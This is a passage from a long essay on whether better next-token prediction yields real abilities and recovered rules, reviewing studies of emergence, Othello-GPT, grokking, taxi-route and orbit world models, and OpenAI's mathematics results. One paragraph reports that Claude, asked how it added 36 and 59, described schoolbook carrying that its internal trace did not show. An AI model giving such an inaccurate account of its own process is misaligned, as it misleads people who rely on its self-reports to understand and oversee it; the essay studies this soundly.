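The smooth curve may hide jumps. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage* suggested that the perplexity curve averages hundreds or thousands of separate plateaus and breakthroughs, much as in Michaud and colleagues' theory that networks learn in discrete units. The commenter also complained that people who extended the curve could not say at what loss a model would gain any particular ability.

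Du and colleagues (2024) tried to do so in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models of different sizes on different amounts of the same data, with the same tokenizer and design. Models that reached the same loss did about equally well on a range of tests, whatever their size. On several harder tests, including MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems, the models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then they improved. The threshold remained when the researchers used a smoother score, so the choice of metric could not account for all of it. (A loss of 2.2 on their text has no connection with the figures for OpenAI's code.)

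Du and colleagues' result supports Pachocki's inference better than his own chart does, because they varied model size and data separately and ability still tracked the loss. But they held constant most of what changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang et al., 2024) compared about thirty public models from many developers. Average benchmark scores rose almost in a straight line as the models compressed fresh text better, with a correlation of around −0.95 between score and bits per character. This does not rule out a threshold, because an average over many questions can rise steadily even if each question has its own threshold, and most of these models were already well above chance.

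Later studies suggest that the link between prediction and ability is less dependable for individual tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues found in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) that a multiple-choice score depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 30% and the three wrong ones 25%, 25% and 20%. It gets the question right. A larger model gives the right answer 40% but one wrong answer 45%, so it gets the question wrong even though it has the lower loss on the correct answer. To forecast the score, a developer would have to forecast how the probabilities of particular wrong answers change with scale. Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined published results in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) and found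 that task performance scaled predictably in only 39% of cases.

Benchmark scores are also open to doubt. *Soft Contamination* reports that adding near-copies of test questions to the training data raises scores. Further training on such copies also raised scores on questions from the same test that the model had never seen. This second effect is a shallow kind of generalisation, because the model gets better at that sort of question without necessarily getting better at the skill behind it. If developers give all models the same practice on a task before testing them, scores follow a cleaner trend, and developers can predict them from much smaller models. Some of the apparent jumps between models must therefore reflect how much preparation each had for the test.

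### New mathematics

Mathematics offers the strongest case that recent models have gained new kinds of abilities. FrontierMath is a collection of difficult problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. Tier 4 contains the hardest, which are research-level. When Tier 4 launched with 50 problems in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026, according to QbitAI's report *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. It then solved the one problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

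The two scores come from different versions of Tier 4. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version with 43 problems, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. A wrong official answer can make a correct solution count as wrong, so the early models may have been somewhat better than their scores suggest. But this explains very little of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% on the full set would equal only 9% on the remaining problems.

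FrontierMath problems have answers that a computer can check, such as a particular number. A model could find such an answer without proving it, by recognising a pattern or testing a conjecture on small cases. A near-perfect score therefore shows that the model can find the answers to very hard problems, but not whether it can justify them.

On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The same model was behind OpenAI's claim about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow the month before. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* mentions a result on where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function cannot lie, and a proof of the Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties, a special class of geometric objects. Both results concern famous conjectures, but neither settles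 the general case.

Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer checks every step. These proofs are very unlikely to contain an invalid step, and the check does not depend on trusting OpenAI or the model. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims, and that the result is new and valuable. For the manuscripts without formal proofs, mathematicians also have to check the reasoning, and OpenAI warned that those results could contain errors. Pachocki calls the output of the 0.76 model "groundbreaking", which is the developer's own assessment. Judging how reliable such a model is would also require knowing how many problems it tried and failed to solve.

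A correct proof of an open problem is nonetheless much better evidence of generalisation than a benchmark score. If nobody had found the answer, the training data cannot have contained it or a near-copy of it, so the model must have combined what it had learned in a way that no text had. In mathematics, this generalisation extends to arguments in which every step has to follow a rule.

It is harder to say that better prediction was responsible. Pachocki reports that the results began to arrive when OpenAI upgraded to the model with a loss of about 0.76. One bad step ruins a proof, as it does the five-digit sum. If a model has a 98% chance of getting each step right, it gets a 200-step proof right 2% of the time. At 99.5% per step, this rises to 37%, and at 99.9%, to 82%. A modest gain in reliability could therefore turn occasional successes into a stream of results, as Pachocki describes.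 But learning in post-training to check its work and correct its mistakes would also make a model more reliable, with no change in the loss of its base model.

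## Have networks recovered known rules from sequences alone?

Nobody has written down the rules of mathematical discovery, so OpenAI's model can't be compared with them. To learn whether a network can find a rule, researchers therefore start with one they know. They use it to generate sequences, train a network on the sequences alone, and look inside the network. A network that predicts well may have found the rule that produced the data, a different rule that gives the same answers, or many partial rules that together cover almost every case. Researchers can't use test scores to distinguish the original rule from an equivalent one, and they may miss the gaps in partial rules if they rely on scores alone.

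### A network that saw only lists of moves

Othello is a two-player game on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so someone with only a list of the squares played must replay the game to know which moves are legal.

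In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on such lists. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start. Nothing in the tokens indicated that B4 is next to C4, or that there was a board at all. The researchers trained one version, known as Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. They trained another on part of a set of about 140,000 championship games and kept the rest for testing.

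In unseen games, Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. The version trained on championship games, which had far less data, made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time. To check whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues removed every game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, from the random training set. The retrained network's error rate was 0.02%. This measure is lenient, though, because a network can pick one legal move without knowing the others.

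### What a probe can and cannot show

Li and colleagues next trained probes to read from the network's activity whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which compute only weighted sums, were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than on an untrained network. Probes that were small two-layer networks were wrong only 1.7% of the time, compared with 26.2% on the untrained network. A flexible probe might work out the board itself from traces of the moves. The result on the untrained network shows that the probe could not do this from the traces that random parameters preserve, but training might have stored the moves in a form that made the board easier for the probe to compute.

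Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, got much better results by changing the question. They trained linear probes to tell whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). These probes were right up to 99.6% of the time, while linear probes for black and white reached only 75%. The colour depends on both the owner and the turn:

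| | Black to move | White to move |
|---|---|---|
| Mine | black | white |
| Yours | white | black |

Suppose the network stores a piece's owner ("mine" or "yours") separately from whose turn it is. A linear probe gives each a score and adds the scores. A piece is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn, and white in the other two cases. The two black cases have the same combined total as the two white ones, because each pair contains "mine", "yours", Black's turn and White's turn once, so no linear probe can score both black cases above both white ones. "Mine" and "yours" also suit the game, since the rules are the same for both players and the network can use one set of calculations for either. The results for black and white were poor because researchers had looked for the wrong property, not because the network lacked a simple record of the board.

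A probe can also succeed when the network stores the same information elsewhere. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, erased the parts of the activity that their linear probe used and trained a new probe on the rest. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, no better than guessing among three answers, so there was no second copy that a linear probe could read.

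### Changing the board inside the network

To test whether Othello-GPT used its internal representation of the board, Li and colleagues adjusted the network's activity partway through its calculation, using gradient descent, until the probe's output changed to a different state for one square. They repeated the adjustment in each later layer, because those layers would otherwise restore information about the old board. If the edited board allowed N legal moves, they took the network's N most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them.

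In 1,000 positions from legal play, the edited network averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when the unedited network's predictions were scored on the same altered boards. Each illegal move displaces a legal one and counts as two errors, so the edited network predicted about one wrong move in every 17 positions. In another 1,000 cases, the edit produced boards that no legal game can reach, and the average was 0.06 errors. The network cannot have memorised the legal moves for boards that never occur. This is much stronger evidence than the probes alone provide, because it shows that the board they read affects the predictions.

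Nanda and colleagues achieved the same control with a simpler edit. They added a "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the activity in each layer. The network then averaged 0.10 errors when they changed a disc's owner and 0.02 when they removed a disc.

They also found that the network's internal board did not fully explain its predictions. From about the thirtieth move, the network often identified all the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in the game, most squares are full and an empty one is more likely to be legal, so a shortcut may be enough. Editing the internal board in late positions still changed the predictions, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edit. The network therefore seems to identify legal moves in several ways.

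*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) repeated the prediction test with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Mistral. Every model made illegal predictions less than 0.1% of the time after training on all the random games, but 34% to 77% of the time after training on only 2,000. Training the models on ordinary text first often made them worse at Othello. Even the fully trained models made errors 2.8% to 6.2% of the time when they had to produce two moves in a row.

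Yuan and Søgaard also compared the models' internal activity, using examples from the same games to find linear maps between pairs of models. These maps gave similarities of 74% to 93% on random games. They consider this stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes. But the models they compared had seen only 20,000 games and still chose illegal moves over a quarter of the time. Two networks could resemble each other because both track the move number or the squares already played. The edits to Othello-GPT are more convincing because they tested whether the network uses the board.

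### One procedure or many local ones?

A network can track the board without updating it as a person would. Replaying a game takes up to 60 steps in sequence, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, found that it used many separate rules, each for a small part of the board. For example, if a player had just placed a disc on A4, and B4 and C4 were both occupied, one rule assigned B4, C4 and D4 to that player, as if the new disc had trapped a line. The rule did not check who owned the discs on B4 and C4, so it was sometimes wrong, and later layers had to correct it.

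The network used neurons that recognised lines of discs to determine which moves were legal. An Othello board has 1,036 patterns that can make a move legal, and single neurons in three of the later layers recognised 75% of them almost perfectly. Other neurons responded mainly to the move number. This is a useful heuristic because nobody can play in a corner during the first few moves, but it is not part of the rules.

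Singh and colleagues automated the search by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. Each tree used at most four yes-or-no questions, such as "is E2 mine?", to predict how strongly the neuron would fire. In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. They then switched off the neurons for one pattern that made a move legal, such as a diagonal. On 48 of the squares, this reduced the move's probability to less than 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases where that pattern made it legal, but in 0.8% of cases where a different pattern did, so the neurons were doing roughly what the trees described. However, the move usually kept at least 1% of its original probability, so other parts of the network must have contributed.

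A commenter on the post by Lin and colleagues objected that a collection of local checks could still be an algorithm. An ordinary program for finding legal moves also checks one line of the board after another. If a computer ran all the checks at once, an observer might see only unrelated tests, even though a few lines of code had generated them.

This objection is strong for legal moves. The 1,036 patterns spell out the rule for each place on the board, and a network that checked all of them exactly would be right on every 8 × 8 board. But it would have stored nearly the same check hundreds of times, and those copies would not extend to a larger board. The objection is weaker for updating the board, where the local rules are sometimes wrong and other rules have to correct their errors. Lin and colleagues could not rule out a compact algorithm somewhere in the network, but thought a collection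 of heuristics more likely. Such a collection would also explain why Othello-GPT still makes occasional mistakes that a short program would not.

### From memorised answers to a rule

In modular arithmetic, researchers have found a much more compact procedure. Modular addition keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number, so 8 + 7 is 3 on a twelve-hour clock. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on parts of tables for such operations and tested them on the missing entries. Each number was a separate symbol, so the networks could learn its meaning only from the equations.

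One network was trained on half the table for division modulo 97. It memorised those examples in under 1,000 steps, but showed very little sign of generalising until 100,000 steps and took about a million to answer nearly all the unseen questions correctly. Power and colleagues called this delayed and often sudden generalisation "grokking". It did not happen for every operation. On x³ + xy² + y, the networks only memorised, even when trained on 95% of the table.

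Weight decay, which is not part of the ordinary prediction loss, helped the networks generalise. It shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, which makes solutions that need large parameters harder to keep. On one operation, networks trained with weight decay needed less than half as many examples to generalise as those trained with most of the other techniques Power and colleagues tried.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what one such network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer to add pairs of numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It memorised those pairs early, and after about 10,000 passes through them it also answered nearly all the others correctly. Training scored only the answers, so the task was much narrower than predicting every token of a text.

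### Adding by turning points on a circle

The network placed the numbers on circles and added their angles. On a twelve-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 7 at 210°. The network does not store the angles themselves, but their sines and cosines, and it combines them using two identities:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

For 8 + 7, these give

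cos(α + β) = (−0.5)(−0.866) − (−0.866)(−0.5) = 0

sin(α + β) = (−0.866)(−0.866) + (−0.5)(−0.5) = 1

The point with cosine 0 and sine 1 is at 90°, which is 3 on the clock. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer's position and this point. The answer 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1.

With 113 numbers on one circle, neighbours would be only 3.2° apart, and a neighbour of the right answer would score 0.998, almost as much as the right answer's 1. The network instead used five circles, on which consecutive numbers are 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 places apart. On these circles, an answer that is one too high scores 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97. With equal weights, these scores add up to −2.0, while the right answer gets 5.

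Nanda and colleagues confirmed this explanation by removing parts of the calculation, which showed that the rotation was necessary and nearly sufficient. Keeping only the output components that belonged to the five circles reduced the loss by 70%. Blocking the directions through which the output layer reads those circles raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of a network that gives all 113 answers the same probability.

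They also used it to look back at training. The network mostly memorised until pass 1,400, then gradually built the rotation until pass 9,400, while its test performance on new pairs hardly changed. Weight decay then removed the memorised answers, which had been interfering, and test performance suddenly improved. So a sudden gain in ability can follow a long period of gradual learning that the test does not detect. Their networks generalised only with weight decay or another form of regularisation, although Power and colleagues' division network generalised without weight decay.

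A person would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more. The network instead rotates points on circles, a different procedure that is also correct for every pair. This network supports claim (a) if the claim requires finding some compact rule that produces the data, but not if it requires finding the same steps that the experimenters' program used.

Networks do not always learn the same procedure. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) calls the rotation method the Clock and describes networks that learned another method, the Pizza, which uses the midpoint between the two numbers' points. On the twelve-hour clock, 7 and 8, 6 and 9, and 1 and 2 all add up to 3, and their midpoints all lie on one line through the centre. But when the two points are almost opposite each other, the midpoint is so close to the centre that the direction of the line is hard to read. Networks often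 used several imperfect copies of the Pizza in parallel. A network's width and the strength of its attention affected which method it learned. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both methods are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm, which combines several coarse clues to identify the answer.

As with "mine" and "yours" in Othello, a network's rule can look complicated until researchers describe it in the right terms. Earlier analyses of modular multiplication had found networks using almost every possible frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that the calculation becomes simple once each number is written as a power of a fixed base. Modulo 7, for example, 4 is 3⁴ and 5 is 3⁵, so 4 × 5 is 3⁹. Powers of 3 repeat every six steps, so this equals 3³, or 6, which is the remainder when 20 is divided by 7. The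 network turns multiplication into addition and can then use circles again.

### How language models add

Claude 3.5 Haiku is trained on general text and uses the same network for arithmetic as for everything else. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, traced how the model adds 36 and 59. It used two paths at once. One estimated that the answer was about 92, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that it ended in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Some of the same internal features for 6 and 9 were also active when Claude predicted the year of a journal volume, so the model had learned a component that it could use outside explicit sums.

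*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou et al., 2024) reports a similar division in a version of GPT-2 trained further on addition. The attention steps mostly handled remainders, and the other steps mostly estimated size. Fourier features describe a number by its position on repeating cycles, such as cycles of two, five or ten. A network that learned addition from scratch lacked the short cycles and was less accurate, but it improved when the researchers gave it number representations from a pretrained model. Pretraining on text had therefore supplied useful parts of the calculation before the model had any specific training in addition.

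A helix, which is shaped like a spring, can store both a number's place in a cycle, as the position around the spring, and its size, as the height. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three language models represented numbers this way, with several cycles at once. They proposed that the models use a version of the Clock to turn the helices for two numbers into the helix for their sum. The models kept much of their ability to add when the researchers replaced parts of the activity with values calculated from a helix. The researchers did not establish exactly how the neurons combine the two helices.

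Nikankin and colleagues reached a different conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They found neurons that each responded to a particular pattern, such as an answer within a certain range or with a certain remainder, and raised the probability of answers that fit it. No single neuron could solve a sum, but together they usually made the right answer the most likely. The researchers called this a "bag of heuristics".

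These accounts partly describe different levels of the same calculation. A helix describes how a model stores numbers, and a heuristic describes when a neuron fires. For example, the ten possible last digits can be placed around a circle, 36° apart. A neuron that fires when the cosine of the angle between the sum's last digit and 5 is above 0.9 will then fire for every sum that ends in 5 and no others, because the cosine for 4 and 6 is only 0.81. On its own, this neuron is a heuristic about last digits, but it could also be one step in a Clock. Another neuron could respond to height along the helix and fire for a range of answers.

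Researchers still disagree about how the model combines these signals. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose a single operation that applies to all pairs of numbers, while Nikankin and colleagues found many contributions with no underlying procedure. To settle this, researchers would have to show whether the neurons' separate conditions follow from one rotation. Anthropic's trace does not settle the question, because it captured only part of Claude's computation. The method it revealed also would not extend easily to long numbers. A rough estimate and a last digit are enough for two-digit numbers, but with ten-digit numbers they leave most of the middle digits undetermined.

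Asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, writing down 5 and carrying the 1. The trace did not show these steps. Human explanations of addition are common in text, and learning to predict them is a separate task from computing the sum correctly in a fixed number of layers. Claude's explanation accurately describes how a person would do the sum, but it is not evidence of how Claude did it.

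## When does an accurate predictor miss the rule?

Othello-GPT almost always predicted legal moves, but in some games a model can do that without tracking the board. In cumulative Connect-4, two players take turns dropping a disc into one of seven columns, choosing any that is not yet full. On a board 1,000 rows high, a program that ignores the game and gives every column a probability of one seventh still predicts a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, used this example to argue that a network can be nearly perfect at predicting the next token without having learned the state of the game. They proposed tests that cover more than the next token and applied them to networks trained on taxi routes.

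### Taxi routes and an impossible map

The researchers used records of taxi rides in Manhattan and a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They wrote each route as a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions such as "N" or "SW", and trained transformers to predict the next direction. One model was trained only on shortest routes, another on routes that would be shortest in varying traffic, and a third on random walks. Given new pairs of starting points and destinations, the models produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time, and 97% of the first model's routes were the shortest possible.

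The new tests rely on a simple property of maps. If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, they can continue in the same ways. If they reach different places, some continuation will sooner or later be possible from one and not from the other. The researchers also forced the models to take detours, by replacing some of their turns with other legal turns:

| Training routes | Next turn legal | Same place, same continuations | Different places told apart | Valid routes with 10% random detours |
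|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | nearly 100% | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Shortest in varying traffic | nearly 100% | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Random walks | nearly 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

When 1% of turns were detours, the share of valid routes from the model trained on shortest routes fell from 99% to 69%. Its training routes averaged about 38 turns, so roughly a third of its routes would have contained a detour, which is about the share that failed. A single detour was apparently enough to make most routes invalid. The random-walk model performed much better, still producing valid routes 74% of the time when three quarters of its turns were random detours, and 51% when detours were just as frequent but each was the legal turn to which the model gave the lowest probability.

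Yet the random-walk model's routes did not fit the real map of Manhattan. Vafa and colleagues took its routes for 6,400 pairs of places and drew the street map they implied, adding a false street only when they could not explain a route otherwise. The map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and flyovers that crossed other streets. As a control, they inserted random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the model's own errors. The resulting map looked much more like Manhattan, so they concluded that the model's errors were not just occasional random mistakes made with a good map.

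### A good map and a weak sense of position

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the random-walk model's internal activity and found an accurate map after all. For 99.6% of intersections, they could detect the taxi's presence from this activity at least 90% of the time. They could usually also read where each street led. To test whether the model used this information, they edited its activity to encode a different intersection, one move from the destination. In 93% of 200 test cases, the model then chose the move that led from that intersection to the destination. Without the edit, it never chose that move.

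The errors occurred when the model lost track of the taxi's position. The model stores over 4,500 intersections in a small part of its activity, so their features overlap. When the signal for the current intersection weakens, the feature for another can become stronger, and the model chooses a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. This happened mostly in situations that were rare in training. Training routes started about 9 moves from their destination, while the pairs of intersections that Vafa and colleagues used to draw the map were typically 32 moves apart. For a similar reason, *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) repeats the taxi test with pairs that do not require longer planning than the training routes did.

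This explanation also points to a weakness in the control with random errors. A model that mistakes one intersection for another makes errors that fit the wrong intersection, and these can distort a reconstructed map in ways that independent random errors would not. But mistaking its position was not the model's only problem. When Beckmann and colleagues reinforced the signal for the correct intersection after every move, the share of routes without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, while the score for giving the same continuations from the same place rose only from 0.52 to 0.69.

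Their defence does not extend to the model trained on shortest routes. By the same strict count, they could identify only 12.7% of intersections in its activity. It did have a "goal compass", an internal signal for the direction of the destination, which helps explain how it could find good routes without a good map. Shortest routes show few of the ways in which streets connect, so random walks provide better evidence about the city.

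### Planets without gravity

A street map is all that one needs to find a taxi's legal moves. With planets, one can predict the paths without knowing what causes them. In the 17th century Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse. Isaac Newton later derived this from a law of gravity, which gives the force between two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r:

F = G m₁m₂/r²

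Newton's law also covers cases that Kepler's ellipses do not, such as three bodies of similar mass pulling on one another. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) asks whether a transformer that predicts orbits has learned Newton's law.

They trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. They divided the range of each coordinate, from −50 to 50 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun), into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a token. The network's predictions of the planets' positions had an R², the share of the variation that the predictions account for, above 0.9999. One step ahead, their mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a forecast that the planets would not move.

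The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict the force on a planet, which means they trained it further on a small set of examples. When they gave it 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it on thousands of other systems and used a program to search for the formula that best matched its predictions. A light planet's mass hardly affects its path, so the force cannot be calculated from the path alone. For this reason, the researchers included two true forces from each test system, which left only the distance to vary.

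On five samples of the network's answers, the search returned five different formulas. One of them was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

and three of the five did not contain the distance at all. The same search found Newton's law all five times when the researchers applied it to a simple method that had access to the true positions, velocities and masses. This is strong evidence that the fine-tuned network was not using Newton's law. It is weaker evidence that the network had five laws of its own, because all five formulas describe one network, and a search through sines and cosines will return something odd whenever the answers are noisy.

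Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models from 2025, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their prompts gave positions and ten true force values for each of five solar systems, but didn't say that the values were forces. The models guessed most of the other values poorly, although Newton's law appears in many texts. The test was small, and the models had to recognise that the law was relevant as well as apply it.

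### The inductive-bias probe

Force is only one quantity that a network might fail to give, so the same researchers devised a more general test called the inductive-bias probe. It fine-tunes the network on many small invented tasks and checks which cases the network treats alike, whereas an ordinary probe reads the network's activity.

Suppose that a walker starts at position 1 on a line of five positions, and that R and L stand for a step to the right or left. Researchers train a network to predict such steps, and then invent tasks in which every position has a random label:

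| Steps | Position reached | Label in task 1 | Label in task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| R R L | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| R R | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| R L R R | 3 | 0 | 1 |

In each task, fine-tuning shows the network the labels for "R" and "R R" only. If the network treats position as what matters, it will give "R R L" the same label as "R", and "R L R R" the same label as "R R". If it goes by the number of steps, it may not. Because the labels are random, the network can only do well by grouping the sequences according to where they lead. Two scores summarise the results over many tasks:

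R-IB = P(same answer | same state)

D-IB = 1 − P(same answer | different states)

R-IB measures whether the network makes similar predictions for inputs that share a state, and D-IB measures whether it makes different predictions for inputs in different states. The researchers rescaled both measures so that a perfect model scores 1 and an uninformative one scores 0.

On the line of five positions, a transformer whose top predictions were always legal scored 0.48 for respecting the state and 0.68 for distinguishing states. An LSTM, an older recurrent design, did better, with 0.78 and 0.92. On Othello, where the state is the board, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62. A network that started with random parameters and was fine-tuned on the same small tasks scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict 20 million games had not improved either score.

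The low score for distinguishing boards may not be strong evidence that the network missed the rule. A network that represents the board square by square will naturally give similar answers for boards that differ in one disc, but random labels require it to treat those boards as unrelated. The score for respecting the state is stronger evidence, because two orders of play that lead to the same board should get the same answer, and the network often gave them different ones.

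Still, the networks had learned something useful about the board. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the Othello transformer to judge which colour had more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a network that started from random parameters. Li and colleagues' edits had also shown that Othello-GPT uses an internal representation of the board to choose moves. A network can evidently use a representation for its original task but transfer only part of it to a new one.

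Part of the reason may be that the networks group boards by which moves are legal next. Networks fine-tuned to reproduce the full board often produced boards with some wrong discs but the right set of legal moves. They also gave more similar answers for different boards with the same legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues found similar grouping in the taxi model, where intersections with the same legal turns had similar features. They consider the grouping helpful there because a model that confuses two such intersections will still choose a legal turn.

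### Kepler, Newton and the designers' choices

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure on orbits to choices in the network's design. The first was dividing coordinates into 7,000 bins, each represented by a token. Every token starts with a random list of numbers, so at the start of training, bin 3,500 is no more similar to bin 3,501 than to bin 12. The network has to learn the order of the bins from the data. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the trained network's tokens with an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. A network that represents positions so roughly cannot accurately calculate distances or their squares.

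They then measured how this spatial map develops in a simpler task, predicting a point that swings back and forth. With V bins and D training tokens, the error of the map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Learning an equally good map with ten times as many bins takes about 14 times as much data. Fewer bins make the map easier to learn but the predictions coarser.

The alternative is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this, but it worked worse than tokens. Liu and colleagues traced this to small errors that built up as the network continued its own predictions, until planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the earlier positions during training taught the network to correct such errors. With suitable noise, it predicted better than the best version with tokens, whatever the amount of data.

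The improved network still didn't compute gravity. When it could see 100 earlier positions, linear probes read the size and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, but the forces only at about 0.9. When it could see only two positions, this reversed, and the forces were readable at about 0.999 and the ellipse at about 0.9. Two positions are too few to fit an ellipse. They are enough for Newton's method, which for a short time step Δt is approximately

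r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − (GM/|r(t)|³) r(t) Δt²

Here r is the planet's position relative to the sun and M is the sun's mass. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the pull of gravity.

This is good evidence that a standard transformer can learn to compute forces from orbits alone. It shows that prediction can lead to the rule, but it doesn't show that better predictors are more likely to learn it. The network with the long context made smaller errors than the one with two positions, so a developer who chose the better predictor would have chosen the one that had learned Kepler's ellipses. Liu and colleagues chose a context of two because they already knew that Newton's law needs only two positions. They had also given every sun the same mass. In the earlier experiment the suns' masses varied, so a network would need at least a third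 position to work out how strongly the sun pulls. Liu and colleagues read the forces from the network but did not edit them, so they have not shown that the network uses them.

The data could not have favoured Newton's laws over Kepler's rule. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another because it was so small, and they computed the paths by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at a given time. Kepler's rule is therefore always right in this data. A network that learns it has found a compact rule behind its data, much as Nanda and colleagues' network found its own correct way to add. But Kepler's rule does not give the forces and would fail in a system where the planets disturb one another.

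### Left undoes right

Physics may be an unfair test, since several rules fit the same orbits. Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, built worlds in which the right answers to unseen questions follow logically from the training data and one rule. A typical world has 1,024 numbered states and two actions, left and right. They chose at random where each left step leads and made right undo left, so if a left step leads from state 2 to state 1, a right step leads from 1 to 2. They showed the network 95% of the steps and tested it on the other 5%, all of which it could have inferred.

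The researchers trained networks on two-step paths in two ways. Suppose that left leads from 2 to 1 and then from 1 to 0. In next-state training, the network receives "2, left, 1, left" and has to predict 0. In what the researchers call compositional training, it receives "2, left, left" and has to predict 0 without being shown the 1 in between.

With next-state training, networks learned all the steps they had seen but were no better than chance on the others. This was true of transformers, recurrent networks and state-space models (the family that includes Mamba). They failed on four kinds of rule:

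- One action undoes another.
- Two actions lead to the same place in either order.
- One action equals two others in succession.
- Repeating an action a fixed number of times leads back to the start.

Detkov and Thomson also tested the rule that left undoes right with larger transformers (up to 10 million parameters), larger worlds and longer training, but accuracy on unseen steps stayed below 1%. When they hid the intermediate states instead, average accuracy on the first three kinds of rule rose to 96%.

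A likely explanation is that next-state training lets the network learn each step separately. It can store the answer 0 for "1, left" without ever connecting state 1 as a starting point with state 1 as a result. If the 1 is hidden, the network has to produce some internal equivalent of it after the first step and start the second step from that. The failure resembles the one on Bachmann and Nagarajan's star-shaped graphs, where seeing the correct earlier steps also allowed a shortcut.

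This result is a problem for the compression argument. In a world where right undoes left, the shortest description stores only the left steps and derives the right steps from them, which takes about half the space of storing both. The network trained on next-state prediction fitted the data perfectly but did not learn this description, because a network that stored both lists could reach the same loss.

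Hiding states did not help with every rule. No network learned to use the rule that repeating an action three, four or five times leads back to the start, even when the training paths were long enough to contain the whole loop.

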